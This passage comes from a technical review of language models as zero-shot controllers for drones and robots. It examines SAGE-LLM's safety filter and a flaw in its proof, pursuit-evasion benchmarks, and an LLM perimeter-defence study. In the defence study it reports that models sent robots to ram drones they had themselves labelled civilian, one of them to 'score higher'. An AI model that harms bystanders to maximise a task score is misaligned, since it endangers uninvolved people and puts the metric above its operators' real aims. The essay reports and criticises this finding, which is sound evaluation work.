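Here α measures how quickly the examples distinguish the intended step from plausible alternatives, β covers difficulties that more examples don't change, and ε is the gap between the real model and the ideal one. Each step has its own values. Because the errors add up, one badly learned step can ruin the whole plan. When Tong and colleagues had a small Llama model add seven-digit numbers, it did worse following a plan with a step it could not do reliably than answering directly.

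The choice of examples affects α. Japan paired with Tokyo and France with Paris could illustrate either "capital" or "largest city", while Australia paired with Sydney rules out "capital". In a related test on countries and sports, Qwen3-235B scored 60% when the examples fit only one rule and 20% when they were ambiguous. A memory bank full of cases where braking and swerving would both have worked is ambiguous in the same way.

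The bound also assumes that somebody supplies the plan and that nothing interferes between steps. With a new hazard, finding the plan may be the hard part, and a pedestrian or an opponent can interfere at any moment.

A model that can perform two operations separately sometimes fails to combine them, for no obvious reason. The model in *BDH-CQ* (2026) learned from examples to move, reflect or rotate a small coloured pattern, and solved all 72 test cases for each operation alone. It also solved all 72 when it had to rotate and move the pattern, but only 47 when it had to reflect and move it.

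Unfamiliar inputs cause a different problem from unfamiliar tasks. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analysed a one-layer transformer with softmax attention, which most language models use. Their model answers a query by giving more weight to examples whose inputs resemble it. If the query is an equal blend of all the training inputs, the model can end up weighting every example equally, which is no better than guessing. This can happen even when the new inputs span the same space as the training inputs. Slight shifts in the inputs did little harm. Transformers can therefore fail on new combinations of inputs even though they can succeed on new combinations of coefficients.

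### From regression to control

These results suggest that a frozen model may handle a new hazard if the hazard combines familiar elements, the model's training covered those elements widely, and the prompt makes the combination clear. A cyclist swerving around a fallen ladder might be such a hazard. Applying the results to control is an analogy, since the theorems concern small models and numerical examples, whereas a zero-shot controller has to recognise the combination from a description alone.

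Regression also lacks feedback, since a wrong answer doesn't change the next question. When a model steers a car, a wrong command changes the car's next state, perhaps to one that no example covers. Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* about a transformer trained to imitate optimal controllers. Low error on the expert's trajectories doesn't guarantee stability or good performance, because the transformer's own actions determine which states it reaches. They therefore certified performance from fresh closed-loop runs on 28 simulated systems. But they used fine-tuned copies of the transformer for systems outside the training set, so the certificates for those systems don't apply to a frozen model.

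Other work comes closer to control without further training. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained two-layer transformers on the motion of one system, and the models could then forecast a different system from a stretch of its past. The error grew with the statistical distance between the two systems. These models only made predictions. Jian, Dai and Yu (2026), in *Learning Nonlinear Systems In-Context*, trained a transformer on synthetic systems, and it could then compute commands for real motors after a handful of examples. It used feedforward control, which works out a command in advance instead of correcting measured errors. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer block can carry out standard reinforcement-learning updates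 within its prompt. Learning from the results of actions is therefore possible in principle, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary language models do it.

*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary language models in a closed loop. Five models controlled the heater and fan of a box, making one decision a minute for about six hours. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 14B followed the target temperature accurately, while smaller models often misjudged what the heater and fan would do. The physics of heaters and fans is common in training text, and a minute is ample time to answer, so the results are weak evidence about how models would handle sudden hazards.

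*How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (Smith, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of in-context control. A small transformer had to swing up and balance a pole hinged to a moving cart, without being given the masses or the pole's length. Its prompt contained up to 50 time steps (1.25 seconds) of the system moving freely. With all 50 steps, the transformer balanced the pole on 86% of 100 new carts from the training range. A fixed controller designed for the average cart did so on 78%, so the transformer's advantage within that range could be due to chance.

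The transformer's advantage was clearer outside the training range. With a long prompt, the transformer did even better on carts with lighter, shorter poles, where the fixed controller always failed, than on familiar carts. With heavier, longer poles, its success fell at the longest prompt length. It balanced some carts after a single time step, which is too little to reveal three unknown quantities, so some of its skill was a memorised default. An LSTM, an older type of network, performed about as well overall, so the ability isn't unique to transformers.

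The transformer's training data also had to include recovery from disturbances. When Smith and colleagues trained it on demonstrations without the random disturbances they normally added near the balance point, success within the training range fell from 86% to 5%. The expert never had to correct a mistake in these demonstrations, so they contained no examples of recovery for the transformer to learn from.

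## Can a language model chase a target among unfamiliar obstacles?

In a pursuit-evasion game, one side tries to catch the other, which tries to escape. Obstacles make this harder for a drone because the quickest route to the target may run through one. SAGE-LLM, the drone controller that Zhao and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a frozen language model to decide when to chase and when to avoid. They say it has strong zero-shot generalisation to new obstacles and a provable safety check on the model's commands. Their experiments support a narrower claim, and the proof has a gap.

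### Who flies the drone

SAGE-LLM has two layers. In the upper layer, a language model reads a description of the scene and chooses an action described in words, and a safety filter checks this action against the positions of the obstacles. In the lower layer, a reinforcement-learning policy flies the drone after the target if the action passes the check. If the action fails, a language model steers the drone out of danger, following the avoidance plan from the upper layer. The language model uses a store of drone knowledge in both layers.

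The language model therefore does little of the chasing and mostly supervises.

This design closely resembles *MSMAR-RL* (Zhao, Zhao and Li, 2025), an earlier system by three of the same researchers. *MSMAR-RL* uses one trained policy to pursue, another to recover from danger, and a network that predicts several steps ahead whether continuing the pursuit would be unsafe. SAGE-LLM keeps the split between pursuit and avoidance but replaces the trained risk predictor and recovery policy with a language model and a geometric filter. Because both systems do the same jobs, *MSMAR-RL* is a useful comparison for SAGE-LLM.

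The filter checks only the verbal action. Once an action passes, the pursuit policy computes its own commands, and nothing in the published design keeps those commands within the approved action. The design also has no second check on the commands that the language model issues while avoiding an obstacle. Any guarantee about the plan would therefore not cover what the drone does next.

### Looking up a strategy

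Zhao and colleagues store their drone knowledge as a graph because ordinary retrieval returns isolated pieces of text, which might contain a recommended manoeuvre but not the circumstances in which it works. The graph's central entry represents the overall scene. One branch leads from what the drone perceives to a strategy, and another from a type of action to control settings. Links also connect entries in the same layer that have similar meanings.

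A query has one part for each layer. The program scores the match between an entry n and the relevant part q of the query as

score = w × similarity(n, q) + (1 − w) × match(n, q).

The similarity term compares meanings, using lists of numbers that a pretrained language model assigns to each text. The match term is 1 if the wording is identical or appears in a list of synonyms, and 0 otherwise. The designers choose the weight w. As a made-up example, suppose w is 0.5 and the graph has an entry for "sphere ahead". A query with those exact words would score 1, while a query about a "pillar ahead" with a similarity of 0.7 and no listed synonym would score 0.35.

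The program then works down through the layers, moving only between linked entries, and looks for the path with the highest sum of

log(score + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm defined when a score is zero. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the scores, so one poor match can sink a whole path. A path with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a product of 0.72 and beats a path with scores of 1 and 0.35.

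The published method sets no minimum score, so the search returns its best path even when that path fits badly. This helps if advice about spheres also works for pillars, but it could do harm if the stored advice is to climb over the sphere and the pillar is too tall. The language model would then have to detect the mismatch itself.

### From a verbal command to a range of directions

An instruction such as "evade left" doesn't specify an exact heading, so Zhao and colleagues represent each action as a central direction plus an angle θ, and count every heading within θ of that direction as one the drone might take. They suggest 10° for precise tracking and 60° for emergency evasion. They call this range of headings a cone, but it is a flat wedge because their directions are two-dimensional.

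For each heading v in the wedge, the filter predicts the drone's position p(v) and measures the distance from there to the surface of every obstacle. Obstacle j is a sphere with centre o_j and radius r_j. The filter keeps the smallest distance and subtracts a safety margin d:

h = min over headings v, min over obstacles j, of ( |p(v) − o_j| − r_j ) − d.

A positive h means that even the worst heading leaves enough room.

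The worst heading is easy to find. Suppose the drone will travel a distance L, the centre of an obstacle is a distance R away, and the angle between the drone's heading and the obstacle is φ. By the law of cosines, the drone ends up

√(L² + R² − 2LR cos φ)

from the centre. This distance shrinks as φ shrinks, so the worst heading is the one that points most nearly at the obstacle.

For example, L could be 100 m and the margin 10 m, with an obstacle of radius 30 m centred 120 m away, 40° to the left of the planned direction. If the drone flew exactly as planned, h would be about 38 m. With a 10° allowance, the worst heading is 30° from the obstacle's centre, and h falls to about 20 m. With a 60° allowance, the wedge includes the heading straight at the obstacle, so h falls to −20 m and the filter rejects the action.

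The wide allowance is meant to give the drone more freedom in an emergency, but it also makes an emergency manoeuvre harder to approve. A wedge of 60° on each side covers a third of all possible headings, and a single obstacle within reach inside it fails the check.

Another weakness of the formula is that it uses only one predicted position per heading. Suppose a sphere of radius 20 m is centered 50 m ahead of a drone that will travel 100 m. The drone's final position is 30 m beyond the sphere's surface, so the heading passes with a 10 m margin even though the path goes straight through the sphere. The software may well use short prediction steps or extra points along the path, either of which would fix this, but the formula doesn't require them.

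### The gap in the proof

A control barrier function must also limit how fast the safety function can fall. To apply this to a whole wedge, Zhao and colleagues choose a few basis directions whose mixtures cover it. Each basis direction i has its own safety function h_i and control law u_i, which satisfy

dh_i/dt ≥ −α_i(h_i) when the drone follows u_i.

Here α_i is an increasing function, such as a constant times h_i. For a heading between the basis directions, they average the safety functions and the control laws with the same weights λ_i, which add up to 1:

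h_v = Σ λ_i h_i and u_v = Σ λ_i u_i.

They then state that dh_v/dt ≥ −α(h_v) when the drone follows u_v, where α is the largest of the α_i. They leave the proof to an appendix, but the inequality does not follow from these conditions alone, because there is a simple counterexample.

In a simple example, a drone has one obstacle directly to its west, at clearance h₁, and another directly to its south, at clearance h₂. The first control law flies south at 3 m/s, which for the moment leaves h₁ unchanged, so it meets its own condition. The second flies west at 3 m/s, which for the moment leaves h₂ unchanged, so it meets its condition too. An equal mixture of the two flies south-west, and each clearance shrinks at 1.5 m/s. If both clearances are 1 m and α(h) is 0.5h, the averaged condition allows a rate of only 0.5 m/s.

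The algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Let b_i be the effect of the controls on h_i. With two basis directions and equal weights, the effect of the averaged controls on the averaged safety function is

½(b₁u₁ + b₂u₂) − ¼(b₁ − b₂)(u₁ − u₂).

The separate conditions limit only the first part. The second part contains cross terms such as b₁u₂, the effect of one direction's controls on the other direction's safety function. In the example, the first part is zero and the second subtracts 1.5.

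Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, deal with the same cross terms in a related problem, which is to determine when checking a few corner states guarantees that a safe command exists at every state between them. In one of their examples, a system has a single control u and two safety constraints. The constraints allow values of u from 0 to 0.625 at state 0 and from 3 to 7 at state 3. At state 1.5, halfway between, one constraint requires u to be at least 1.5 and the other at most 1.36, so no safe command exists.

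Their remedy for mixing commands is an extra condition on every pair of corner points. In the notation used here, it is

(b_i − b_j)(u_i − u_j) ≤ 0.

In the drone example the left side is 6, so the check would catch the problem. Mousavi and colleagues also assume that certain functions are concave, meaning their graphs are straight or bend downwards. Zhao and colleagues' stated result includes neither the pairwise condition nor any concavity assumption.

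They also need concavity for a later step. Even without cross terms, the separate conditions limit the fall in h_v to the average of the α_i(h_i), but the result requires the limit to be α of the average clearance. If α(h) = h² and the two clearances are 0 and 2, the average of α is 2 but α of the average is only 1, so the separate conditions permit a faster fall than the result does. A designer can avoid this problem by making each α_i a constant times h_i, provided no clearance is negative.

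If all the basis directions share one safety function, both problems disappear and any mixture of safe commands is safe. The b_i are then identical, so the cross-term correction is zero, and there is only one clearance, which leaves nothing to average.

The filter in SAGE-LLM uses the minimum in the formula for h, not the averaged function. The minimum is the better choice because an average can be positive even when the drone has hit an obstacle. For example, clearances of 10 m and −2 m average 4 m. But a result about averages doesn't carry over to a minimum. The formula also doesn't limit how fast h can change, and h has kinks where the nearest obstacle changes, while the paper's definition of a barrier function requires a smooth one. The filter is best understood as a useful, cautious look-ahead check without a proof of safety. Some test runs broke the safety rules with the filter on,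 which is consistent with this reading.

### The safety test

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues placed five stationary spheres in a simulated airspace. The pursuer had to intercept a drone that flew in a straight line at constant speed, without trying to escape. They compared SAGE-LLM with four trained systems. One ignored the obstacles, another was penalized for collisions, a third learned under an explicit safety constraint, and the fourth was the 2025 system with a separate recovery policy.

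| Controller | Success rate | Safe-step rate | Safe-episode rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit policy, no safety training | 92% | 90.57% | 52% |
| Penalty for collisions | 56% | 92.93% | 60% |
| Explicit safety constraint | 60% | 97.52% | 48% |
| Separate recovery policy | 64% | 98.29% | 80% |
| SAGE-LLM | 90% | 99.73% | 92% |

SAGE-LLM caught the target almost as often as the policy that ignored obstacles, and it had the best safety figures. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but every success rate and safe-episode rate is consistent with 50 runs per controller. On that assumption, SAGE-LLM had 46 safe runs (95% interval 81% to 97%) and the recovery system had 40 (67% to 89%), so this difference could be due to chance. SAGE-LLM also succeeded in 45 runs, compared with 32 for the recovery system, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

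The competing methods' scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In *MSMAR-RL*, whose percentages are consistent with 21 runs, a policy trained only to pursue succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 92% here. A policy trained with a collision penalty never caught the target there, but the corresponding policy here succeeded in 56% of runs. The recovery system scored about the same in both studies.

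The older study also timed the successful chases, which took 87 seconds with the recovery system and 49 with the pursuit-only policy. Zhao and colleagues report no times for SAGE-LLM, so its high success rate may come with slower captures. It also isn't entirely clear how serious a violation is. They describe one as a collision with an obstacle, but the 2025 study, from which they took their measures, counted any approach within 1,000 m of an obstacle as a failure.

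A bigger difficulty is that none of the rivals had SAGE-LLM's filter, which uses the exact centre and radius of every sphere. The plain pursuit policy might have produced similar results without a language model if it had been given this filter and a simple rule for steering away from the nearest obstacle. Comparing SAGE-LLM with that combination would have tested the language model much more directly.

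### Moved, added and taller obstacles

In the generalisation experiment, the target tried to escape. It chose its manoeuvres by treating the chase as a matrix game, in which a table gives the outcome for each pair of choices the two drones can make. Zhao and colleagues tested every system on the three held-out suites: one with the spheres moved, one with three or eight spheres, and one with cylinders added.

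Most of the results appear in plots without listed numbers. With the spheres in random positions, the pursuit policy without safety training succeeded slightly more often than SAGE-LLM but was much less safe. As the number of obstacles increased, most of the safety-trained baselines caught the target far less often, while SAGE-LLM's success rate stayed fairly high. SAGE-LLM also kept a high safety rate among the cylinders.

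Exact figures for SAGE-LLM are available only for random positions, where it succeeded in 80% of runs and completed 85% without a violation. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, but the obstacles may not be the reason, because the target's behaviour changed along with the layout.

The cylinders are the most novel of the three changes, but the filter needs no new reasoning to handle them. The paper doesn't explain how the filter represents them, but an infinitely tall cylinder is a circle when seen from above, so the formula for a sphere works if it is given a centre and a radius and all distances are horizontal. The cylinders are harder for whichever controller is steering, because it can no longer escape by climbing.

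All the obstacles stand still, and the drone never has to recognize one, estimate its size from a camera image or predict its movement. Zhao and colleagues list sudden threats among the dangers they aimed to study, but none of the three suites contains one. The results show that the whole system copes with new arrangements of simple, fully described shapes, but they are very little evidence of how it would handle a hazard that the sensors miss or the software cannot describe.

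The comparison with SAGE-LLM is also a weak test of what training can achieve, because the rivals trained on one fixed layout. Their failures may come from that narrow training more than from reinforcement learning itself. The 2025 recovery system, however, was designed for a changing number of obstacles. Its network has a fixed number of input slots, fills the unused ones with zeros and ignores them, then gives more weight to the most urgent obstacles. The researchers tested it with random starting positions and showed it flying among cylinders that stood for buildings.

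### Which parts do the work

In an ablation experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed the filter, the knowledge graph or both, and repeated the test with randomly placed spheres.

| Filter | Retrieval | Success rate | Safe-step rate | Safe-episode rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 99.68% | 85% |
| Yes | No | 55% | 99.05% | 90% |
| No | Yes | 70% | 97.12% | 45% |
| No | No | 50% | 98.81% | 60% |

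Without the filter, retrieval raised the success rate from 50% to 70% but cut the share of clean runs from 60% to 45%. The share of unsafe steps also more than doubled, from 1.19% to 2.88%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the stored knowledge encourages aggressive manoeuvres, which would make sense because it is largely about how to win a pursuit. But if each version had 20 runs, as the multiples of 5% suggest, the number of clean runs fell by only three.

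The evidence is stronger for the filter than for retrieval. The two versions with the filter had a combined 35 clean runs out of 40, against 21 out of 40 for the two without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The two versions with retrieval had a combined 30 successes out of 40, against 21 out of 40 for the two without it, which is promising but borderline. The filter also seems to help whether or not retrieval is on, so the safety gain probably comes from geometry that engineers supplied and not from the model's general knowledge.

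Another experiment ran the full system with six different language models. Qwen-max succeeded in 80% of runs and Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, in 50%. The other four, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek Chat and GLM-4.5, scored 70% or 75%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that success rises strongly with model size, but Qwen3-32B did slightly better than the much larger Qwen3-235B. Only the smallest model scored well below the others, and with 20 runs per model, even the gap between its 10 successes and Qwen-max's 16 could be chance.

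They also argue that the filter keeps the drone safe whichever model controls it. The safe-step rates, all above 98.5%, seem to support this. The safe-episode rates are less reassuring, because 35% of the runs with Qwen3-8B included a violation, compared with 15% for Qwen-max and GLM-4.5. If the filter guaranteed safety, a weaker model would catch fewer targets but not break more safety rules.

Every version in these experiments includes both a language model and the trained pursuit policy, so the ablation measures only what the filter and the knowledge graph add to a language model. Nobody has measured the language model's own contribution. It may well help by choosing sensible ways round an obstacle, particularly when the filter has rejected the first plan, but an ordinary path planner might do that too.

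### What broader training can achieve

In *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained pursuers that transfer to new maps without a language model. Each map is a graph of junctions connected by streets. The pursuers and the evader act at the same time, and each either moves to a neighbouring junction or stays put. The pursuers win when at least half of them are next to the evader, so a team of two needs only one pursuer there.

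The method begins by solving each training map exactly. The program labels every position where the pursuers have already won with a 0. It then works backwards, assigning a 1 to positions from which they can force a win in one move, a 2 to those that need two moves, and so on. Once every position has a number, the pursuers' best strategy is to minimize it and the evader's is to maximize it. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

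This calculation is too slow to repeat whenever a road closes. With two pursuers and one evader on a map of 500 junctions, there are 500³, or 125 million, possible positions. Lu and colleagues therefore used the exact solutions only for training. They generated 76 maps, each in a smaller and a larger version, and trained one neural network across all of them. On each map, the network played against the best possible evader and was also rewarded for choosing the same moves as the best pursuer. Because that evader has no weaknesses to exploit, this training reduces the overfitting to particular opponents that Bajcsy and colleagues found.

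They then tested the network on ten maps it had never seen, including the streets around Times Square and the Sydney Opera House. It played 500 games on each map against the best possible evader, with no further tuning. Its success rate ranged from 60% to 100% and averaged about 85%. A simple script that always took the shortest route to the evader averaged about 27%, and the exact solution won every game. The network did far better than the script on most maps but fell well short of perfect play on four.

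Lu and colleagues also trained new evaders specifically to beat the network on the test maps. The network's success rate against them was between 56% and 100%, so the new evaders found few weaknesses that the best possible evader hadn't already exposed.

Much of this success depended on how the researchers described the maps. For each junction, the network received the shortest distance to every pursuer and to the evader. These distances mean the same thing on any map and are quick to recalculate. Performance on new maps fell sharply when Lu and colleagues supplied coordinates instead. In both this system and SAGE-LLM, people turned an unfamiliar scene into familiar quantities before the controller received it.

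The 85% can't be compared directly with SAGE-LLM's 80% because, in the street game, both sides know exactly where everyone is, nobody has momentum and a pursuer can't crash. The game tests pursuit but doesn't measure safety. Still, the result shows that a frozen trained policy can handle new layouts if its training was varied enough.

Work on drones is closer to this task. *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains a team of pursuers for unknown environments and deploys the policy on real drones. The policy controls each drone's thrust and rotation directly, and part of its network predicts where the evader will go when the pursuers can't see everything. A policy trained this way would be a much stronger rival for SAGE-LLM than one trained on a single layout.

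Trained systems can also take over the language model's supervisory job. *ReSwitch* (2026), published in August, combines a pursuit policy with a recovery policy and concentrates on when to switch between them. A network estimates the chance that continuing the chase will lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps. If the estimate is too high, a planner simulates switching to recovery immediately, after one more step, after two more, and so on, using a model of how the evader is likely to respond. It discards any option that enters an unsafe area or takes too long to recover. Among the rest, it picks the one with the highest value of

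γ^κ × V,

where κ is the number of steps until the drone is safe again, V is how promising its position will then be for the chase, and γ is slightly below 1, so that delays reduce the score.

As an illustration, suppose γ is 0.95. Switching now would make the drone safe after 10 steps in a position worth 0.6, for a score of about 0.36. Waiting three steps would make it safe after 12 steps in a position worth 0.8, for a score of about 0.43, so the planner selects waiting. The drone carries out only the first action, and then the planner repeats the calculation. If no option is safe, the drone starts recovery immediately.

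SAGE-LLM has no comparable calculation, because it switches to avoidance as soon as the filter rejects a plan. *ReSwitch* reports better safety than competing methods, with a smaller loss of pursuit performance. It assumes a known map that gives the centre and radius of every obstacle, so, like SAGE-LLM's filter, it would not protect against an obstacle missing from that map.

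## Can a language model plan against opponents and tell threats from harmless objects?

An opponent, unlike a sphere or cylinder, reacts to the drone that is avoiding it, and it may also look like something harmless. Acharya and colleagues tested language models on both difficulties in July 2026, using a simulated team of four robots that defends a region against intruders. SAGE-LLM flies its drone with a trained policy, but their system has only conventional controllers beneath the language model, so no part of it has trained on the game.

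### Four defenders and up to four intruders

The defenders start around the edge of the region, and between one and four intruders start near the opposite corner of the arena. A game lasts at most 60 simulated seconds. Each robot senses only a cone ahead of it, and a team's planner has information about an opponent only while one of the team's robots can see it. The defenders' planner also receives a list of areas and how long ago any robot last looked at each, which helps it decide where to send a scout.

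The defenders' main choice is whether to ram an intruder or capture it. Ramming takes one defender, is quick and earns 1 point, but it disables that defender for the rest of the game. A capture requires two defenders to get close to the intruder at the same time. It takes longer, but it earns 2 points and disables neither defender. If any intruder reaches the region, the defenders lose at once. The researchers explain this trade-off in the prompt, but they describe a capture as worth 2 points more than ramming. Under their scoring rule, the difference is 1 point.

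Fleeing intruders have an unrealistic advantage. Their controller receives the paths that the defenders have just planned and steers away from them, whereas a real opponent would have to guess those paths. The defenders' controllers predict an intruder's path by holding its current velocity constant.

For each number of intruders, Acharya and colleagues ran ten games from different random starting positions, with new plans every three seconds, and ten more with new plans every five. That makes 80 games per planner. The table combines the results from both intervals.

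| Planner | Rammed per game | Captured per game | Left the arena per game | Games with a breach | Games that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 28 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0 | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 19 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.14 | 20 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.03 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 42 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 1.79 | 0 | 39 | 3 |
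| Rule-based | 0.03 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 23 | 22 |

GPT-5 Nano had the fewest breaches, but more than half of its games ran out of time. Its defenders can have dealt with every intruder in at most 16 games, compared with 35 for Llama 3.3. Keeping intruders out for a minute may be good enough in practice, or the intruders may just have been hesitant. The results don't show which, because the same model planned for both teams.

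This matters most for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where more than one intruder per game left the arena, compared with almost none for the other language models. Acharya and colleagues interpret this as a defence that contains threats and tolerates some escapes. But Gemini also commanded the intruders and may have told them to flee too often. In that case, its low number of breaches reflects weak attacking.

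*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having 14 models play each other in a turn-based war game with limited sight. Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its matches. Reasoning before each move helped a lot. Qwen3-8B won 30% of its matches with reasoning and 8% without. Several win rates are exact thirteenths, which suggests that those models played each of the other 13 only once, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The models also had no time limit on their moves, whereas a robot facing an intruder would have to act quickly.

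In the robot game, Llama relied on ramming and had the most breaches, perhaps because each collision removed a defender. But DeepSeek preferred captures and had almost as many breaches, so preferring captures wasn't enough to keep breaches low.

The rule-based planner and all the language models except Qwen captured more intruders when they planned less often. DeepSeek's average rose from 0.65 captures per game when planning every three seconds to 1.13 when planning every five. Two robots have to reach an intruder together to capture it, so frequent changes of plan may disrupt captures. But the intruders also received new orders less often, which would have made them easier to catch.

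### What the rule-based planner shows

The rule-based planner did better than most of the language models on both captures and breaches. The 95% interval for its breach rate is about 20% to 39%, so GPT-5 Nano's 24% and Gemini's 25% aren't clearly better, but Llama's 53% and DeepSeek's 50% are clearly worse.

The paper's main text gives the planner's rule only for the intruders, but an appendix adds rules for the defenders and describes the planner as a baseline for both teams. The planner's results therefore almost certainly come from scripted defenders playing scripted intruders. The planner never played against the language models, so its score doesn't prove that it would defend as well as they do against the same attack.

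The defenders' script also can't have worked quite as the appendix describes. When it detects an intruder, the two closest defenders engage, and with the default settings one gets the capture role and the other the ramming role. A capture needs two robots in the capture role, so this script should never capture anything, yet it averaged about one capture per game. The researchers may have used other settings, or the simulator may count a capture whenever two defenders get close, whatever their roles. In the second case, some of the language models' captures may have been accidental too.

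### Replies that the software can't use

The software can use a plan only if the model writes it in the expected format. Qwen3-30B produced 518 unusable replies in its 40 games with three-second planning and 345 in the other 40. Forty full-length games with three-second planning would need 1,600 plans, 20 for each team in each game. If every unusable reply was a separate plan, about a third of Qwen's plans in the three-second games failed, and probably more, because nearly all its games ended early. DeepSeek produced 14 unusable replies in total, and the other four models produced no more than one each.

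After repeated failures, the software told the defenders to hold the perimeter or the intruders to attack. With this default, Qwen had the most captures of any planner and slightly fewer breaches than Llama or DeepSeek. The captures may be explained by the fact that intruders that always charge straight in are easier to catch. Acharya and colleagues were right to exclude Qwen from the main comparison, but somebody who saw only the game results might not have noticed the problem.

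### Hostile drones, civilian drones and birds

In the image test, the defenders' planner also receives a picture of each contact and must judge whether the contact is hostile. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash took part, because the other models don't accept images. Each played 80 games. The researchers replaced any game that had no hostile drone. Each contact had a 15% chance of being a bird and a 15% chance of being a civilian drone, so 80 games would contain about 25 of each on average.

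The models almost never engaged a bird, but Gemini sent robots after civilian drones 134 times in its 80 games, and the other two did so less often but still dozens of times. The 134 probably counts each assignment, since it can't all be different drones. Two robots chasing one drone through several rounds of planning would then be counted several times.

The models sometimes engaged drones they had described as civilian. Acharya and colleagues print nine replies about civilian drones, one from each model for each of three pictures. The models ordered an engagement in all nine, although in three they had described the drone as civilian. In one, Claude noted the civilian markings but sent a robot to ram the drone, as the "most efficient" way "to resolve the ambiguity". In another, Gemini ordered a capture to "score higher". The prompt mentions wasted effort as the only downside of engaging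 a harmless object, although a real attack on somebody's camera drone would do far more harm than that. The scoring rule has no penalty for engaging harmless objects, so the models had little reason to hold back.

The test provides little evidence about unknown objects. The prompt names all three kinds of contact and describes birds as easy to recognise by their outline and civilian drones as the hard case. The test used only nine pictures, three of each kind, and one of the bird pictures showed a contact that no defender ever detected.

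The results from Acharya and colleagues suggest that resemblance to a known threat is a bigger problem than variety. Birds and civilian drones were equally common and equally harmless, but civilian drones have the same four-rotor shape as hostile ones. In their explanations, the models often identified hostile drones by their payload. Relying on payload could mislead them in new cases, since a delivery drone carries a parcel and a hostile drone may carry nothing visible. The paper doesn't report how often a model dismissed a hostile drone as harmless, which would be the more dangerous mistake.

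Each picture also stays the same regardless of the contact's distance, orientation or movement. A real camera would show a distant drone as a few pixels, and the planner would have to guess or lose time waiting for a better view. A still picture also leaves out useful evidence, such as a bird's wingbeats.

The arena is flat, so nothing can pass overhead. Robots detect everything inside their cone of vision, and there is no wind, sensor noise or communication delay. The researchers acknowledge these simplifications and don't claim the results apply to real robots. Newer models may also make fewer of these mistakes.

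### Chasing a spacecraft

MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a set of pursuit games for a public competition using Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly realistic orbital physics. In *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators*, Rodriguez-Fernandez, Carrasco and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to fly a pursuer against four scripted evaders. One made no evasive manoeuvres, another fired its engine at random when the pursuer was near, another fled at full thrust once the pursuer came within a set distance, and the last accelerated steadily along its orbit.

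A worked example with step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-3.5 against all four evaders. Its average closest approach was 15 to 22 m with the example and 269 to 330 m without it, and the latter was worse than a naive baseline agent. The same prompt worked against several kinds of opponent, which is modest evidence that the skill transfers. But all four evaders followed simple scripts, and the researchers had developed their prompts by trying variations in the same simulator.

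Malformed output was a more serious failure here than in the robot game, because an unusable command ended the run or froze the pursuer. One malformed reply also tended to lead to more, since it stayed in the conversation used to generate the next reply. The researchers reduced the problem by writing a correct first reply themselves. In one version, they also inserted hand-written replies when the predicted closest approach was 60 seconds away. This helped in the competition, but they acknowledge that it made the agent less general.

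In the later study, Carrasco and colleagues also tested models whose weights they had changed. The table shows results against the evader that flees at full thrust.

| Pilot | Fine-tuned? | Average closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a worked example | No | 21.7 m |
| GPT-3.5 trained on two human games | Yes | 159.8 m |
| LLaMA-3-8B | No | 140.7 m |
| LLaMA-3-8B trained on 25 games by a scripted bot | Yes | 29.4 m |
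| The scripted bot | No language model | 36.4 m |
| Model predictive control | No language model | 47.9 m |
| Human player | No language model | 6.3 m |

A frozen model achieved the best result of any language model, though its example contained a human-written piloting rule. Fine-tuning helped LLaMA much more than GPT-3.5, probably because LLaMA had far more games to learn from. A reinforcement-learning policy averaged 2,346 m, but this is weak evidence against reinforcement learning because the game is poorly suited to training such a policy. It can't run faster than real time or in parallel copies.

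Distance is also only part of the competition score, which is

score = (0.1d)² + (0.5v)^1.5 + (0.1f)^1.25 + 0.01t,

where d is the closest distance in metres, v the speed at that moment, f the fuel used and t the time taken. Lower is better. The scripted bot's best score was 64 and the human player's was 72, while the best fine-tuned LLaMA scored 184. The bot follows a few rules: line up with the target, accelerate while there is still room to brake, and slow down if the approach is too fast. Its best distance of 34 m adds only 12 points, and its lowest fuel use adds 23. Fuel adds at least 112 points for the best-scoring LLaMA. Carrasco and colleagues don't give a score for GPT-3.5 with the worked example, so its short distances may also have been expensive.

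The published response times for GPT-3.5 are unreliable. For all five versions in the fine-tuning experiment, the best time in milliseconds matches the best competition score to two decimal places. Applying the scoring formula to the distance, speed and fuel figures gives these same numbers, so the error is probably in the times.

The GPT-3.5 agent came second in the first competition, behind a method based on differential equations. MIT AeroAstro's *AeroAstro at SciTech 2025* (2025) reports that the same group came second again in 2025. The researchers credit their entry to a mixture of prompting and fine-tuning, so these rankings aren't evidence of what a frozen model can do on its own.

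### Adding a guard

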